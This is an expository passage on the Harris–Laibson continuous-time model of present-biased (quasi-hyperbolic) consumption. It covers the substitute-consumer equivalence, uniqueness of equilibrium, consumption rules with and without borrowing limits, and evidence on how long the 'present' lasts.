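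For the present-biased consumer, the direct cost is c. The rise in p also leads this consumer to cut consumption, by c/(ρp) per unit of p, and the cut is a benefit because the consumer was overspending. Each unit of consumption given up loses utility u′(c) = βp and keeps wealth worth p, a gain of (1−β)p. The total gain is (1−β)c/ρ, and the net cost of a higher p is

$$c-\frac{(1-\beta)\,c}{\rho}=\psi c,\qquad \psi=\frac{\rho-(1-\beta)}{\rho}.$$

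For ĥ to match h, the substitute must therefore consume ĉ = ψc. The utility function that produces this behaviour is

$$\hat u(\hat c)=\frac{\psi}{\beta}\,u\!\left(\frac{\hat c}{\psi}\right)+\frac{\psi-1}{\beta}.$$

Its slope is u′(ĉ/ψ)/β. Setting the slope equal to p gives u′(ĉ/ψ) = βp, which is the present-biased consumer's condition with c = ĉ/ψ. It remains to check that the levels of h and ĥ agree. Under constant relative risk aversion, cu′(c) = 1 + (1−ρ)u(c), and since p = u′(c)/β,

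$$pc=\frac{1+(1-\rho)\,u(c)}{\beta}.$$

Using this to replace pc in both functions gives

$$h(p)-\hat h(p)=\frac{u(c)}{\beta}\,\big[\rho-(1-\beta)-\rho\psi\big]=0,$$

because ρψ = ρ − (1−β) by the definition of ψ. The two equations are identical at positive wealth, and a small adjustment to û makes them identical at zero wealth too. Theorem 4 of the article, which Harris and Laibson call value-function equivalence, follows: a function v is a value function of the present-biased consumer if and only if it is a value function of the substitute.

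### Existence and uniqueness

The substitute's value function gives, for each level of wealth, the least upper bound of the expected payoffs that the substitute can attain. A set of numbers has only one least upper bound, so the substitute has exactly one value function, and by value-function equivalence the present-biased consumer does too. Since u′ is strictly decreasing, the condition on consumption then allows only one consumption rule. The instantaneous-gratification model therefore has exactly one equilibrium, which is Theorem 5.

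The proof requires the least upper bound to be finite. When ρ is below 1, utility has no upper limit, and wealth that grows fast enough could make expected utility infinite. Harris and Laibson exclude this by assuming

$$\mu<\frac{\gamma}{1-\rho}+\tfrac12\rho\sigma^2\qquad\text{if }\rho<1.$$

For example, with γ = 0.05, ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.17, the expected return μ must be below 10.7% a year. When ρ is 1 or more, no limit on μ is needed.

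The theorem allows any rule that makes consumption depend on wealth, whether or not the two are proportional. So if guessing a simple rule yields an equilibrium, that equilibrium is the only one. The theorem does not cover rules under which selves punish earlier lapses, because the restriction to Markov strategies excludes them.

### Equal values, different consumption

The two consumers get the same value from any given level of wealth, but at positive wealth the present-biased consumer spends more, by a factor of 1/ψ. This factor is large when the bias is strong and the consumer does not much mind uneven consumption.

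| Relative risk aversion ρ | Ratio c/ĉ when β = 0.7 | Ratio c/ĉ when β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | no finite value |
| 1 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

The substitute chooses the best possible plan, while the present-biased consumer follows an inferior one. For the two to reach the same value, the substitute must get less utility from any given level of consumption. With logarithmic utility and β = 0.5, the formula for û reduces to

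$$\hat u(\hat c)=\ln\hat c-0.307.$$

The penalty of 0.307 a year is the loss from overspending in the earlier example. With logarithmic utility, this loss is the same for every v′, so a constant penalty is enough.

Harris and Laibson note in their earlier draft that the present-biased consumer runs down wealth whenever the substitute does and, because their consumption differs, may also run it down when the substitute saves.

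Barro found a different kind of equivalence. With logarithmic utility and no borrowing limit, a person whose discount rate declines with delay consumes exactly as a time-consistent person with a suitable constant discount rate would. In this model, the person and the time-consistent substitute share a value function but consume differently. To predict the person's spending, one has to find v from the substitute's problem and then apply u′(c) = βv′, or, at positive wealth, divide the substitute's consumption by ψ.

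### A separate utility function at zero wealth

The penalty in û offsets the loss from overspending. A consumer with no wealth may be unable to overspend, because the borrowing limit caps consumption at labour income y. This consumer receives utility u(y) a year for ever. A substitute with utility û would receive only û(y), which is lower, so the two values would not match.

Harris and Laibson therefore give the substitute a second utility function, û₀, which applies only at zero wealth. For consumption up to ψy, û₀ equals û. Between ψy and y, it follows the tangent to û at ψy, which reaches u(y) when consumption is y.

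With logarithmic utility, β = 0.5 and y = 1, the line starts at ĉ = 0.5, where û is −1 and its slope is 2. The line rises to 0, the logarithm of 1, at ĉ = 1, where û is −0.307. The substitute therefore gets a bonus of 0.307 a year for consuming all its income while it has no wealth.

The straight line is needed because the two consumers respond differently to v′(0). Both spend all of y when v′(0) is below u′(y)/β. As v′(0) rises above that, the present-biased consumer gradually spends less, but the substitute must jump from y to ψy at the threshold, because above it the substitute has to consume a fraction ψ of what the present-biased consumer does. The substitute will make this jump only if it is indifferent between y and ψy there, and the straight line makes it so. At that one value of v′(0), the substitute therefore has many best choices, while the present-biased consumer has only one,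 y.

Laibson and Maxted's continuous-time model doesn't need û₀ because it treats zero wealth differently. Shocks add to or subtract from wealth directly, and the consumer declares bankruptcy when wealth runs out. Bankruptcy has the same fixed value for both consumers, so û alone is enough to prove equivalence and uniqueness.

### What the convergence argument leaves unproved

The derivation of the single equation from the present-future model assumed that v, w and their first two derivatives converge as λ grows. Harris and Laibson consider a rigorous proof beyond the scope of their article and only outline one.

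In the outline, consumption at positive wealth stays finite, and v and w stay within fixed limits as λ grows. Any sequence of equilibria with ever higher λ therefore has a subsequence along which the value functions and their first two derivatives converge at positive wealth. Its limit solves the instantaneous-gratification equation. By the uniqueness theorem, this equation has only one solution, so every convergent subsequence has the same limit and the whole sequence converges to it.

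The theorem does not depend on convergence, because one can also derive the equation directly by assuming that each self lasts only an instant. But the claim that the equation describes people whose present is short but not infinitely short does depend on it. The earlier draft states a theorem that the present-future model has exactly one equilibrium above some value of λ, and that w/β converges to v as λ grows. Harris and Laibson do not prove either result in that draft, and the final article repeats the claim of uniqueness at large λ without a proof.

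### When present bias exceeds risk aversion

The substitute consumer exists only if ψ is positive, that is, if 1 − β is less than ρ. Harris and Laibson interpret 1 − β as the strength of the desire to consume now and ρ as the strength of the desire to smooth consumption. As ρ falls toward 1 − β, the ratio 1/ψ grows without limit.

If 1 − β is greater than ρ, the current self spends all its wealth at once, and every later self lives on labour income. Each self expects its successors to consume very fast, so it consumes faster itself to spend the wealth before they do. The falling marginal utility of consumption limits this process when ρ is high, but not when ρ is below 1 − β.

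Spending everything in an instant yields almost no utility. With ρ = 0.4, utility c^0.6/0.6 and no labour income, consuming one unit of wealth evenly over a year yields 1.67 units of utility, compared with 0.16 over a day and 0.002 over a second. As the spending time shrinks to zero, consuming the wealth adds nothing to v, so v = u(y)/γ at every level of wealth. Extra wealth then has no value (v′ = 0), and the condition u′(c) = βv′ is consistent with infinitely fast consumption.

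The condition that excludes this extreme outcome is fairly weak. Harris and Laibson cite empirical estimates of ρ between 0.5 and 5 and values of β between 0.5 and 1. Within these ranges, the condition fails only when both parameters are at their lowest values, where 1 − β equals ρ.

### Utility with no lower bound

The derivation from the present-future model assumed that utility is bounded below. If it isn't, as with logarithmic utility, the stream (1−β)u(c) could be worth minus infinity no matter how short the present is, and w would not approach βv.

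The final equation does not need the assumption, because its lower bound on v, u(y)/γ, is finite whenever labour income is positive. But at any finite λ, the game that leads to the equation still has the pathological equilibria described earlier.

In the well-behaved equilibria, the lower bound on w stays finite as λ grows, so the earlier convergence argument still applies. These equilibria therefore approach the unique solution of the limiting equation.

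For these utility functions, uniqueness therefore depends on the choice of bounds. The theorem shows that only one solution satisfies them, and they exclude the equilibrium in which no self ever consumes. Harris and Laibson justify the lower bound on economic grounds, saying they expect the selves to coordinate at least well enough to live on labour income.

### Other utility functions

The uniqueness proof does not require constant relative risk aversion. Let ρ(c) = −cu″(c)/u′(c) be relative risk aversion at consumption c, and let π(c) = −cu‴(c)/u″(c) be relative prudence, which measures how strongly risk encourages saving. When ρ is constant, π = ρ + 1.

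To construct a substitute for a more general utility function, one starts from h(p) and works backwards:

$$\hat u(\hat c)=\min_{p>0}\{h(p)+p\hat c\}.$$

This works only if h could be the payoff of someone who optimises. Such a payoff falls as p rises, because the person pays p for every unit consumed. It is also convex in p, because for each fixed ĉ the payoff is a straight line in p, and the highest of many straight lines is convex. For the present-biased consumer's h, these properties require

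$$\rho(c)>1-\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2-\beta)\,\rho(c)>(1-\beta)\,\pi(c).$$

With constant relative risk aversion, the second inequality reduces to the first.

In the online appendix, Harris and Laibson extend both theorems to utility functions for which ρ(c) stays between two positive numbers ρ_min and ρ_max and π(c) stays between ρ_min + 1 and ρ_max + 1. The limit on present bias becomes

$$1-\beta<\frac{\rho_{\min}}{1+\rho_{\max}-\rho_{\min}},$$

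and the upper limit on μ uses ρ_min in place of ρ. If relative risk aversion varies between 1 and 3, β must be above two thirds. If it is always 1, any positive β will do. The more risk aversion varies with consumption, the less present bias the proof can accommodate.

Some utility functions violate these conditions and have no substitute consumer, but equilibrium may still be unique. Harris and Laibson state in the earlier draft that the present-future model has a single equilibrium at large λ even if the inequalities hold only at high levels of consumption, but they do not prove this.

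### Removing the noise in returns

So far, returns on wealth have been random. If σ = 0, the second-order term disappears and the equation becomes

$$\gamma v=(\mu x+y)\,v'+h(v').$$

This first-order equation is easier to solve, but economists have found multiple equilibria, sometimes a continuum, in deterministic models of present bias. Harris and Laibson show that the substitute consumer, with the same û and û₀, can be used here too. The deterministic version therefore has only one value function.

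However, the value function can have a kink. If μ lies between γ and γ/β, the function's slope jumps up at some level of wealth. With γ = 0.05 and β = 2/3, this happens for returns between 5% and 7.5%. A function has no single slope at a kink, so it cannot satisfy the differential equation there in the ordinary sense. Harris and Laibson therefore use a more general definition, the viscosity solution, which allows only certain kinks. Since u′(c) = βv′, consumption drops abruptly as wealth rises past the kink. Random returns remove both the kink and the drop in consumption.

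The deterministic value function is also the limit of the random one as σ goes to zero. To prove this, Harris and Laibson compare the substitute facing slightly random returns with the substitute facing certain returns. When σ is small, the first can do hardly any better than the second, because nearly the same paths of wealth are open to both. The first can also do nearly as well by copying the second's consumption rule. The difference between their values therefore goes to zero as σ does.

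Harris and Laibson present this as a way of selecting an equilibrium, and compare it to trembling-hand perfection in game theory, in which players make rare mistakes. Every position in the game then occurs with some probability, so a player cannot rely on a threat that would be foolish to carry out. Random returns have the same effect here, because from any positive level of wealth the consumer reaches every other positive level with some probability.

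Laibson and Maxted give an example of equilibria that this procedure removes. A person with logarithmic utility, β = 0.4 and δ = 0.95 has wealth but no income, earns no interest, and decides once a year how much to consume. Nothing is random. In one equilibrium, every self consumes 11.6% of wealth. In others, consumption follows a sawtooth as wealth rises. It increases one-for-one with wealth until it reaches 15.8% of wealth, then drops to 8.2%, and the pattern repeats.

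The sawtooth works as a punishment for overspending. Suppose wealth is 100, one of the points where consumption drops as wealth rises. The self consumes 8.21 and leaves 91.79, which is the next such point down, so its successor consumes 7.54. If the self consumes slightly more than 8.21, its successor falls just below that point and consumes about 14.46. The self keeps its spending down to avoid this binge. Moving all the drop points up or down together gives a continuum of such equilibria.

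Shortening the periods does not remove the sawtooth equilibria. With periods of one ten-thousandth of a year, consumption still swings between annual rates of 8.9% and 17.8% of wealth, while the equilibrium without a sawtooth has a rate of 12.8%. Only the equilibrium without a sawtooth remains in the continuous-time model with vanishing noise, where its rate is (−ln δ)/β, also 12.8%. The order of the two limits therefore matters. The sawtooth equilibria disappear if one makes the present instantaneous before removing the noise, but if returns are certain from the start, they exist however short the periods are.

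In the earlier draft, Harris and Laibson suggest that one could use a similar procedure to choose among the equilibria that Krusell and Smith found in discrete time, but they do not work it out.

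## Solving the consumption problem with and without a borrowing limit

The uniqueness theorem shows that there is only one consumption rule but does not give a formula for it. A person with no labour income consumes a constant fraction of wealth, and the fraction can be found in a few lines of algebra. There is no general formula for a person who has labour income and cannot borrow, but one can still work out exactly how consumption behaves as wealth runs out.

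### No labour income: a constant fraction of wealth

With y = 0, doubling a person's wealth doubles every consumption path they can afford. Under constant relative risk aversion, this does not change how they rank the paths. It is therefore natural to guess that consumption is proportional to wealth. Leaving out the constant in u, and taking ρ ≠ 1, the guess is

$$c(x)=\alpha x,\qquad v(x)=B\,\frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}.$$

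The condition u′(c) = βv′ gives α^(−ρ) = βB. Substituting the guess into the equation for v and dividing by v gives

$$\gamma=\beta\alpha+(1-\rho)\left(\mu-\alpha-\tfrac12\rho\sigma^2\right).$$

Wealth has cancelled, so the guess works at every x. Solving for α gives the formula that Harris and Laibson report:

$$\alpha=\frac{\tilde\gamma}{\rho+\beta-1},\qquad \tilde\gamma=\gamma-(1-\rho)\left(\mu-\tfrac12\rho\sigma^2\right).$$

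With γ = 0.05, β = 2/3, μ = 0.06, σ = 0.17 and ρ = 2, the risk-adjusted return μ − ½ρσ² is 0.0311, so γ̃ is 0.0811 and α is 0.0811/1.667 = 0.0487. Without present bias, the denominator would be 2 and α would be 0.0405. Present bias therefore raises consumption by a fifth at every level of wealth. It also reduces the expected growth of wealth from 1.9% to 1.1% a year. After 30 years, expected wealth is 40% above its starting level, compared with 79% for an unbiased person.

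The ratio of the two fractions is ρ/(ρ+β−1), which equals 1/ψ, the factor by which the present-biased consumer's consumption differs from the substitute's. Under constant relative risk aversion, û is u multiplied by one constant and shifted by another. With no labour income, the substitute therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased person with the same ρ and γ.

In this example, overspending lowers v by as much as losing 4% of wealth would. This loss is small relative to the extra consumption because the unbiased fraction maximises v, and near a maximum even a sizeable error has a small effect.

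The formula requires γ̃ to be positive. When ρ is above 1, this sets a minimum for the expected return, because utility could otherwise fall toward minus infinity as wealth dwindles. The minimum is −2.1% a year for ρ = 2 and 5.98% for ρ = 5. At ρ = 5 the assumed return of 6% is barely high enough, and the person consumes only 0.02% of wealth a year. The condition is unnecessary if the person has labour income, because they can always live on that income.

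### The fraction when the present has length

The same guess also solves the present-future model. Let w(x) = Cx^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), and define

$$k=\tilde\gamma+(1-\rho)\alpha.$$

If the person consumes the fraction α of wealth for ever, k is the rate at which expected discounted utility shrinks with delay. The equations for v and w and the condition u′(c) = w′ then become

$$kB=\alpha^{1-\rho},\qquad (k+\lambda)C=\alpha^{1-\rho}+\lambda\beta B,\qquad C=\alpha^{-\rho}.$$

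Eliminating B and C gives

$$\frac1\alpha=\frac{1-\beta}{k+\lambda}+\frac{\beta}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is the area under the expected discount function, with k in place of γ. Under logarithmic utility k equals γ, and this is Barro's rule that the person consumes one divided by that area. For other values of ρ, the fraction α also appears inside k. Multiplying out gives the quadratic

$$\rho(1-\rho)\alpha^2+b\alpha-\tilde\gamma(\tilde\gamma+\lambda)=0,\qquad b=(2\rho-1)\tilde\gamma+\lambda(\rho+\beta-1).$$

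Dividing by λ and letting λ go to infinity leaves (ρ+β−1)α = γ̃, the earlier formula.

In their online appendix, Harris and Laibson work out which root is the equilibrium. When ρ is below 1, one root is negative, so the positive one counts. When ρ = 1, the squared term disappears and α = γ(γ+λ)/(γ+βλ). When ρ is above 1, both roots are positive and the smaller one counts. One formula covers every ρ other than 1:

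$$\alpha=\frac{b-\sqrt{b^2+4\rho(1-\rho)\tilde\gamma(\tilde\gamma+\lambda)}}{2\rho(\rho-1)}.$$

With ρ = 2 and a present that averages one month, the roots are 0.0486 and 10.07. At the larger root, the person would consume at an annual rate of about ten times current wealth. Wealth would shrink so fast that utility fell faster than discounting reduced its weight, so k would be negative and the value function v would be minus infinity.

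As λ rises from zero to infinity, the correct root rises from γ̃/ρ to γ̃/(ρ+β−1). A higher λ brings the extra discount forward, which makes saving less attractive.

Harris and Laibson look only for proportional rules here, but they state that the uniqueness result for the instantaneous-gratification model also holds without labour income.

### Why saving behaviour alone does not reveal β

Under logarithmic utility the formula reduces to α = γ/β, the result Barro obtained for a very short present. If γ is 2% and β is between one half and two thirds, the person consumes between 3% and 4% of wealth a year. An unbiased person with a discount rate of 3% to 4% would consume the same share. Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Supplementary Appendix for “Constrained Optimal Discounting”*, describe it as an established result that data on consumption and saving alone cannot distinguish quasi-hyperbolic from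 exponential discounting under logarithmic utility.

With constant returns and no labour income, the same is true for other values of ρ. An unbiased person with discount rate γₑ consumes the fraction [γₑ − (1−ρ)(μ−½ρσ²)]/ρ of wealth. Setting this equal to α gives

$$\gamma_e=\gamma+(1-\beta)\alpha.$$

In the example with ρ = 2, γₑ is 6.6%. Someone who knows only that a person consumes 4.87% of their wealth each year cannot tell whether that person has a discount rate of 5% and β = 2/3, or a discount rate of 6.6% and no present bias.

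To see where the extra term comes from, differentiate the equation for v with respect to wealth, allowing for labour income, and replace u′(c) by βv′:

$$\big[\gamma+(1-\beta)c'(x)-\mu\big]v'=(\mu x+y-c+\sigma^2x)\,v''+\tfrac12\sigma^2x^2v'''.$$

An unbiased person's equation has the same form without the term (1−β)c′(x). Present bias therefore acts like a higher discount rate, and the increase depends on how much of an extra unit of wealth later selves would spend. The equation with this term is the continuous-time counterpart of the generalised Euler equation, and Harris and Laibson derive a version of it in their earlier draft. When consumption is proportional to wealth, c′(x) is always α, so the effective discount rate is the same at every level of wealth, and an unbiased person with that discount rate would consume the same amount.

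Observing the same person under different long-run returns could help detect the bias, but only if ρ is already known. If μ rises from 6% to 8% in the example, γₑ rises from 6.6% to 7.0%, whereas an unbiased person's discount rate would stay the same. When returns are certain, an unbiased person with discount rate γ/β and risk aversion (ρ+β−1)/β (here 7.5% and 2.5) would consume the same fraction of wealth as the biased person at every rate of return, so the two can't be told apart if ρ is unknown. Under logarithmic utility, changes in returns don't help even if ρ is known, because α does not depend on them.

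Barro suggested looking at commitment instead. Unbiased people gain nothing from being able to commit to future consumption, so this ability would not change their behaviour. In one of Barro's simulations, people with a declining discount rate and logarithmic utility suddenly become able to commit for ever. Their consumption immediately rises by 76%, because they can now consume more today and force their later selves to save. Consumption falls below its no-commitment path after 1.9 years and rises permanently above it after 41 years. These effects are large because the simulation assumes strong initial impatience, with a discount rate that starts 50 percentage points above its long-run level. When the rate starts only 10 points above, consumption initially rises by 14%.

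Other kinds of choice can also help identify β. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) studies people who choose repeatedly among a few options and foresee their own bias. It uses exclusion restrictions, which typically assume that some observed variable affects what people expect in the future but not what they gain today. The data then usually identify both discount factors, but the estimates tend to be imprecise because such restrictions do not capture preference reversals well.

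### The last self before wealth runs out

With labour income and a borrowing limit, consumption is no longer proportional to wealth, so c′(x) varies. *Present Bias Unconstrained* (Maxted, 2025) obtains closed-form expressions in richer models by assuming that hard borrowing limits do not bind in equilibrium. A binding limit leads present-biased consumers to behave in ways that no unbiased consumer would.

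Suppose the person is running down their wealth and will live on labour income y once it is gone. Let c̄ be the rate of consumption just before the wealth runs out. Harris and Laibson find c̄ by asking whether the last self with any wealth would gain by saving a small extra amount dx.

Saving dx costs this self u′(c̄)dx in utility. Its successor would otherwise have to live on y, but can now continue consuming at the rate c̄ for a little longer. Since this uses up wealth at the rate c̄ − y, the extra time is

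$$dt=\frac{dx}{\bar c-y}.$$

During that time the successor's utility is higher by u(c̄) − u(y) per unit of time, which the current self multiplies by β. In equilibrium the current self must be indifferent, so u′(c̄)dx = β[u(c̄) − u(y)]dt, or

$$u'(\bar c)=\beta\,\frac{u(\bar c)-u(y)}{\bar c-y}.$$

The differential equation for v gives the same condition. At zero wealth, γv(0) = u(y), and just above zero the equation becomes γv(0) = u(c̄) + (y−c̄)v′(0). The condition follows from these two equations and u′(c̄) = βv′(0).

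For β = 2/3, ρ = 3/4 and y = 1, the condition becomes

$$\bar c^{-3/4}(\bar c-1)=\tfrac83\left(\bar c^{1/4}-1\right).$$

Substituting s = c̄^(1/4) and dividing by s − 1 gives 5s³ − 3s² − 3s − 3 = 0, whose only positive solution is s ≈ 1.363, so c̄ = s⁴ ≈ 3.45. The person consumes about three and a half times their income until the money is gone, and then exactly their income. Consumption drops instantly by 71%, even though the person anticipated the drop.

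The last self does not save to soften the fall in consumption when wealth runs out, because its successors would spend the savings so fast that it would gain nothing. Marginal utility is 0.395 just before wealth runs out and 1 just after, or 0.667 when multiplied by β, so saving a unit of wealth would be worthwhile if the successors spread it thinly over the lean period. Instead, they would spend it at a rate of 3.45, which yields only 0.592 units of utility per unit of wealth. Multiplied by β, this is 0.395, exactly what the last self gains by spending the unit itself.

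Without present bias there would be no drop. Because marginal utility declines, u′(c̄) is less than the average gain [u(c̄) − u(y)]/(c̄ − y) whenever c̄ is above y. An unbiased self would therefore save a little more, and would keep doing so until consumption approached y smoothly.

The condition contains β, the utility function and income, but not the expected return, its volatility or the long-run discount rate. The drop becomes smaller as risk aversion rises or present bias weakens:

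| Relative risk aversion ρ | c̄ as a multiple of income, β = 2/3 | Drop | c̄ as a multiple of income, β = 1/2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.45 | 71% | 11.4 | 91% |
| 1 | 2.40 | 58% | 4.92 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 33% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.17 | 14% | 1.30 | 23% |

When ρ = 2, the solution is c̄ = y/β. An observer who knows ρ could therefore, in principle, infer β from the drop in consumption, but not from consumption that is a constant fraction of wealth.

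The borrowing limit also makes overspending worse. With β = 2/3 and ρ = 3/4, a present-biased person without labour income consumes 1.8 times as much as an unbiased one. With labour income of 1 and a return below γ, an unbiased person with almost no wealth consumes almost exactly 1, while the present-biased person consumes 3.45. The ratio rises above 1.8 because the substitute consumer spends faster to reach its bonus at zero wealth sooner, consuming 1.92 near zero wealth.

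### How consumption depends on the expected return

The drop occurs only if the person chooses to spend all their labour income once wealth is gone. That choice depends on the expected return μ. Harris and Laibson prove that there are three cases, separated by the long-run discount rate γ and a higher threshold μ₁. They illustrate the cases with the parameters just used, plus γ = 0.05 and σ = 0.17.

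| Expected return | Example | At zero wealth | As wealth rises above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below γ | 4% | Consumes all income | Consumption jumps to c̄, then rises |
| Between γ and μ₁ | 7% | Consumes all income | Consumption jumps to c̄, then falls, then rises |
| Above μ₁ | 9% | Saves part of income | Consumption rises without a jump |

The pattern arises because the substitute consumer must choose between running down wealth to collect the bonus at zero and forgoing the bonus to accumulate wealth. When returns are low, running wealth down is better however rich the consumer is. When returns are high, accumulating is better even for a consumer who starts with nothing. At intermediate returns, the choice depends on wealth, because a richer consumer would have to wait longer for the bonus.

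The threshold μ₁ is the return at which the substitute, starting with nothing, is indifferent between the two. One finds it by solving the problem of a consumer who has the utility function û at every level of wealth and so never gets the bonus. This consumer's value at zero wealth increases with μ when μ is above γ, and μ₁ is the return at which that value reaches u(y)/γ.

If returns are certain, the threshold has a simple formula. A person who never comes up against the borrowing limit can treat future wages as wealth worth y/μ and consume

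$$c=\alpha\left(x+\frac y\mu\right).$$

This is feasible at zero wealth only if α ≤ μ, or equivalently μ ≥ γ/β. With γ = 0.05 and β = 2/3, the threshold μ₁ is 7.5%. At a riskless return of 9%, α is 0.066 and the person consumes 73% of total income (wages plus returns) at every level of wealth.

### Why consumption can fall as wealth rises

The middle case is the strange one, because a person with slightly more wealth spends less. Letting x go to zero in the differentiated equation for v removes the terms in σ and gives the slope of consumption just above zero wealth:

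$$c'(0^+)=\frac{\gamma-\mu}{\rho(\bar c-y)/\bar c-(1-\beta)}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so consumption rises with wealth if μ is below γ and falls if μ is above γ. In the example, the denominator is 0.199. The slope is 0.05 at a return of 4% and −0.10 at 7%, so at 7% a small addition to wealth lowers annual consumption by a tenth of the addition.

The reason is easiest to see if returns are certain. Suppose that the substitute will run out of wealth after T years. An extra unit of wealth can earn μ until then, and the consumer discounts its eventual value at γ. Its value today is therefore

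$$v'(x)=v'(0)\,e^{(\mu-\gamma)T}.$$

T is longer when the consumer has more wealth. If μ is above γ, the marginal value of wealth, v′, rises with wealth. The present-biased person has the same v and sets u′(c) = βv′, so they consume less as they get richer.

The feedback between selves described earlier adds to this. At a return of 7%, the effective discount rate γ + (1−β)c′(x) just above zero wealth is 1.7%, well below γ. Consumption is still very high there, but each self has an unusually strong reason to leave a little more wealth to later selves.

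Consumption starts to rise again once wealth is high enough. If returns are certain, it first drops abruptly at the kink in the value function described earlier. Above this point the substitute saves, but the present-biased person consumes 1.8 times as much and so still runs wealth down. In the earlier draft, Harris and Laibson show that the person runs wealth down at every positive level of wealth when the return is certain and lies between γ and γ/β. If that return is 7%, for instance, the person consumes 111% of total income at high wealth.

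Small changes in the return can have very different effects near the boundaries between the cases. In simulations with μ equal to γ, consumption is almost flat over a considerable range of low wealth. As μ approaches μ₁ from below, the part of the consumption function that falls with wealth becomes steeper and narrower, until consumption rises to c̄ and drops almost back to y within a tiny range of wealth. This spike disappears above μ₁, so a slight rise in the return past that point can cut the consumption of someone with a little wealth from more than three times income to roughly income.

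### What changes when the person can trade a bond

Harris and Laibson regard the stretch where consumption falls with wealth as an artefact of having only one asset. On that stretch v′ rises, so the value function v is convex. A person there would like to gamble, because they gain more from winning a fair bet than they lose from losing it.

If a risk-free bond is available, the person can gamble by selling it short and putting the proceeds into the risky asset. Harris and Laibson state without proof that large enough positions of this kind make the value function concave everywhere. Its slope then never rises with wealth, so consumption never falls as wealth grows. The result requires that a person who cannot borrow against wages can still borrow heavily to invest. Households that cannot borrow this way are closer to the original model, in which consumption still falls over a range of wealth.

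Two other predictions hold with or without the bond. Random returns keep consumption smooth at positive wealth, and consumption can still drop when wealth runs out, a drop that is impossible in the same model with exponential discounting. In discrete time, however, adding a bond removes neither the downward-sloping stretches nor the sudden drops in consumption at positive wealth.

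## How short the present must be for the limit to be accurate

An instantaneous present is mathematically convenient, but people give extra weight to a longer period, perhaps the next few minutes or the rest of the day. The limiting equation describes them well only if a present of that length produces nearly the same behaviour as an instantaneous one.

### How long the present lasts

Most studies of time preference reveal little about the length of the present, because they ask people to choose between sums of money at different dates. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, found that more than 60% of the empirical papers they collected used such choices. Someone who takes the money today need not spend it today. For the choice to show when a person wants utility, they must consume every payment as soon as it arrives, which people would do only if they were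 completely myopic or completely unable to smooth their spending.

Drinks and unpleasant work are more informative, because people experience them at a known time. In *Time discounting for primary rewards*, McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007) offered thirsty people small amounts of juice or water at exact times, such as 2 ml now or 3 ml in five minutes. Reward-related brain areas were more active when one of the options was immediate than when both were delayed. In a second experiment, the earliest drink in any choice came after ten minutes, and choices that included it produced no extra activity. This suggests that a drink ten minutes away already counts as a future reward, although the evidence concerns brain activity and not the choices people made.

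Harris and Laibson cite the same study's estimate that people discount food and drink by 50% over an hour. In the present-future model with β = 0.5, the expected weight on utility an hour away is 0.50 if the present lasts ten minutes on average, but 0.98 if it lasts a day. A drop that large within an hour therefore points to a present that lasts minutes, or a λ in the tens of thousands.

Experiments with work give looser limits on the length of the present. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, asked 100 people over seven weeks how many tedious transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. People chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which implies a β of about 0.83. The extra discount applied even to the earliest future date offered. Reddinger (2025)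 had people divide thirty to fifty minutes of work between two weeks, and compared choices made two days before the workday with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to be carried out, so experiments that carry out each choice only with some probability may underestimate it.

Augenblick (2016) registered an experiment, *Short-term discounting in real-effort task*, to estimate the shape of discounting over short delays. Laibson and Maxted cite Augenblick's 2018 paper on the subject, along with the drink and transcription studies, as evidence that people discount sharply (β below 0.9) over minutes to days. Harris and Laibson consider λ = 365 the appropriate value, which makes the present last one day on average.

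The present may not have a sharp end. *Are people really more patient than other animals* reports that people discounted drinks delayed by only seconds, and that a smooth hyperbola-like curve described their choices well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that researchers still understand the structure of time preferences poorly. But an upper bound on the length of the present is more useful for judging the limit than an exact figure, and these experiments put that bound at days rather than months.

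### The error when consumption is proportional to wealth

Without labour income, the present-future model has an exact solution for every λ, so one can compare it directly with the limit. Harris and Laibson did this for the parameters used earlier: γ = 0.05, β = 2/3, an expected return of 6% and volatility of 17%. The table shows the percentage of wealth the person consumes each year.

| λ | Average present | ρ = ½ | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 5 |
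|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never ends | 4.72 | 5.00 | 4.05 | 0.0200 |
| 0.1 | Ten years | 7.97 | 6.43 | 4.63 | 0.0214 |
| 1 | One year | 12.3 | 7.33 | 4.84 | 0.0214 |
| 12 | One month | 14.0 | 7.48 | 4.86 | 0.0214 |
| 52 | One week | 14.1 | 7.50 | 4.87 | 0.0214 |
| 365 | One day | 14.2 | 7.50 | 4.87 | 0.0214 |
| ∞ | An instant | 14.2 | 7.50 | 4.87 | 0.0214 |

Consumption changes very little as λ rises above 12. With a present of one month, consumption is 1.5% below its limiting value when ρ = ½, and at most about 0.2% below it in the other columns. The person spreads their wealth over many years, so starting the extra discount after a month rather than a day hardly affects consumption.

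Harris and Laibson also derive an approximation for large λ, from which one can estimate the error for other parameters. As a share of limiting consumption, the shortfall is roughly

$$\frac{\beta(1-\beta)\,\tilde\gamma}{(\rho+\beta-1)^2}\cdot\frac1\lambda,$$

where γ̃ is the adjusted discount rate defined earlier. The error is proportional to 1/λ, so halving the length of the present halves it. It grows quickly as ρ falls toward 1 − β, the point at which the limiting consumer would spend everything at once. At ρ = 0.4 with the same β, a one-month present lowers consumption from 26.2% of wealth to 24.5%, an error of 6%. With a one-day present, the error is about 0.2%.

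This comparison leaves out the main difficulty of discrete time. When every self consumes the same fraction of wealth, an extra unit of saving always changes the next self's consumption by the same amount, so no self can gain by steering its successor to a particular level of wealth. With labour income and a borrowing constraint, a self can gain this way, but the present-future model then has no simple solution to compare with the limit.

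### One saving problem at several time-steps

Laibson and Maxted tested the limit numerically in a buffer-stock model, in which a household holds wealth partly to absorb shocks. Each period the household receives income, experiences a random gain or loss, and decides how much of its cash on hand to consume. These shocks represent everything that disturbs its finances, including investment returns, medical bills and broken appliances. The household cannot borrow, but it can declare bankruptcy.

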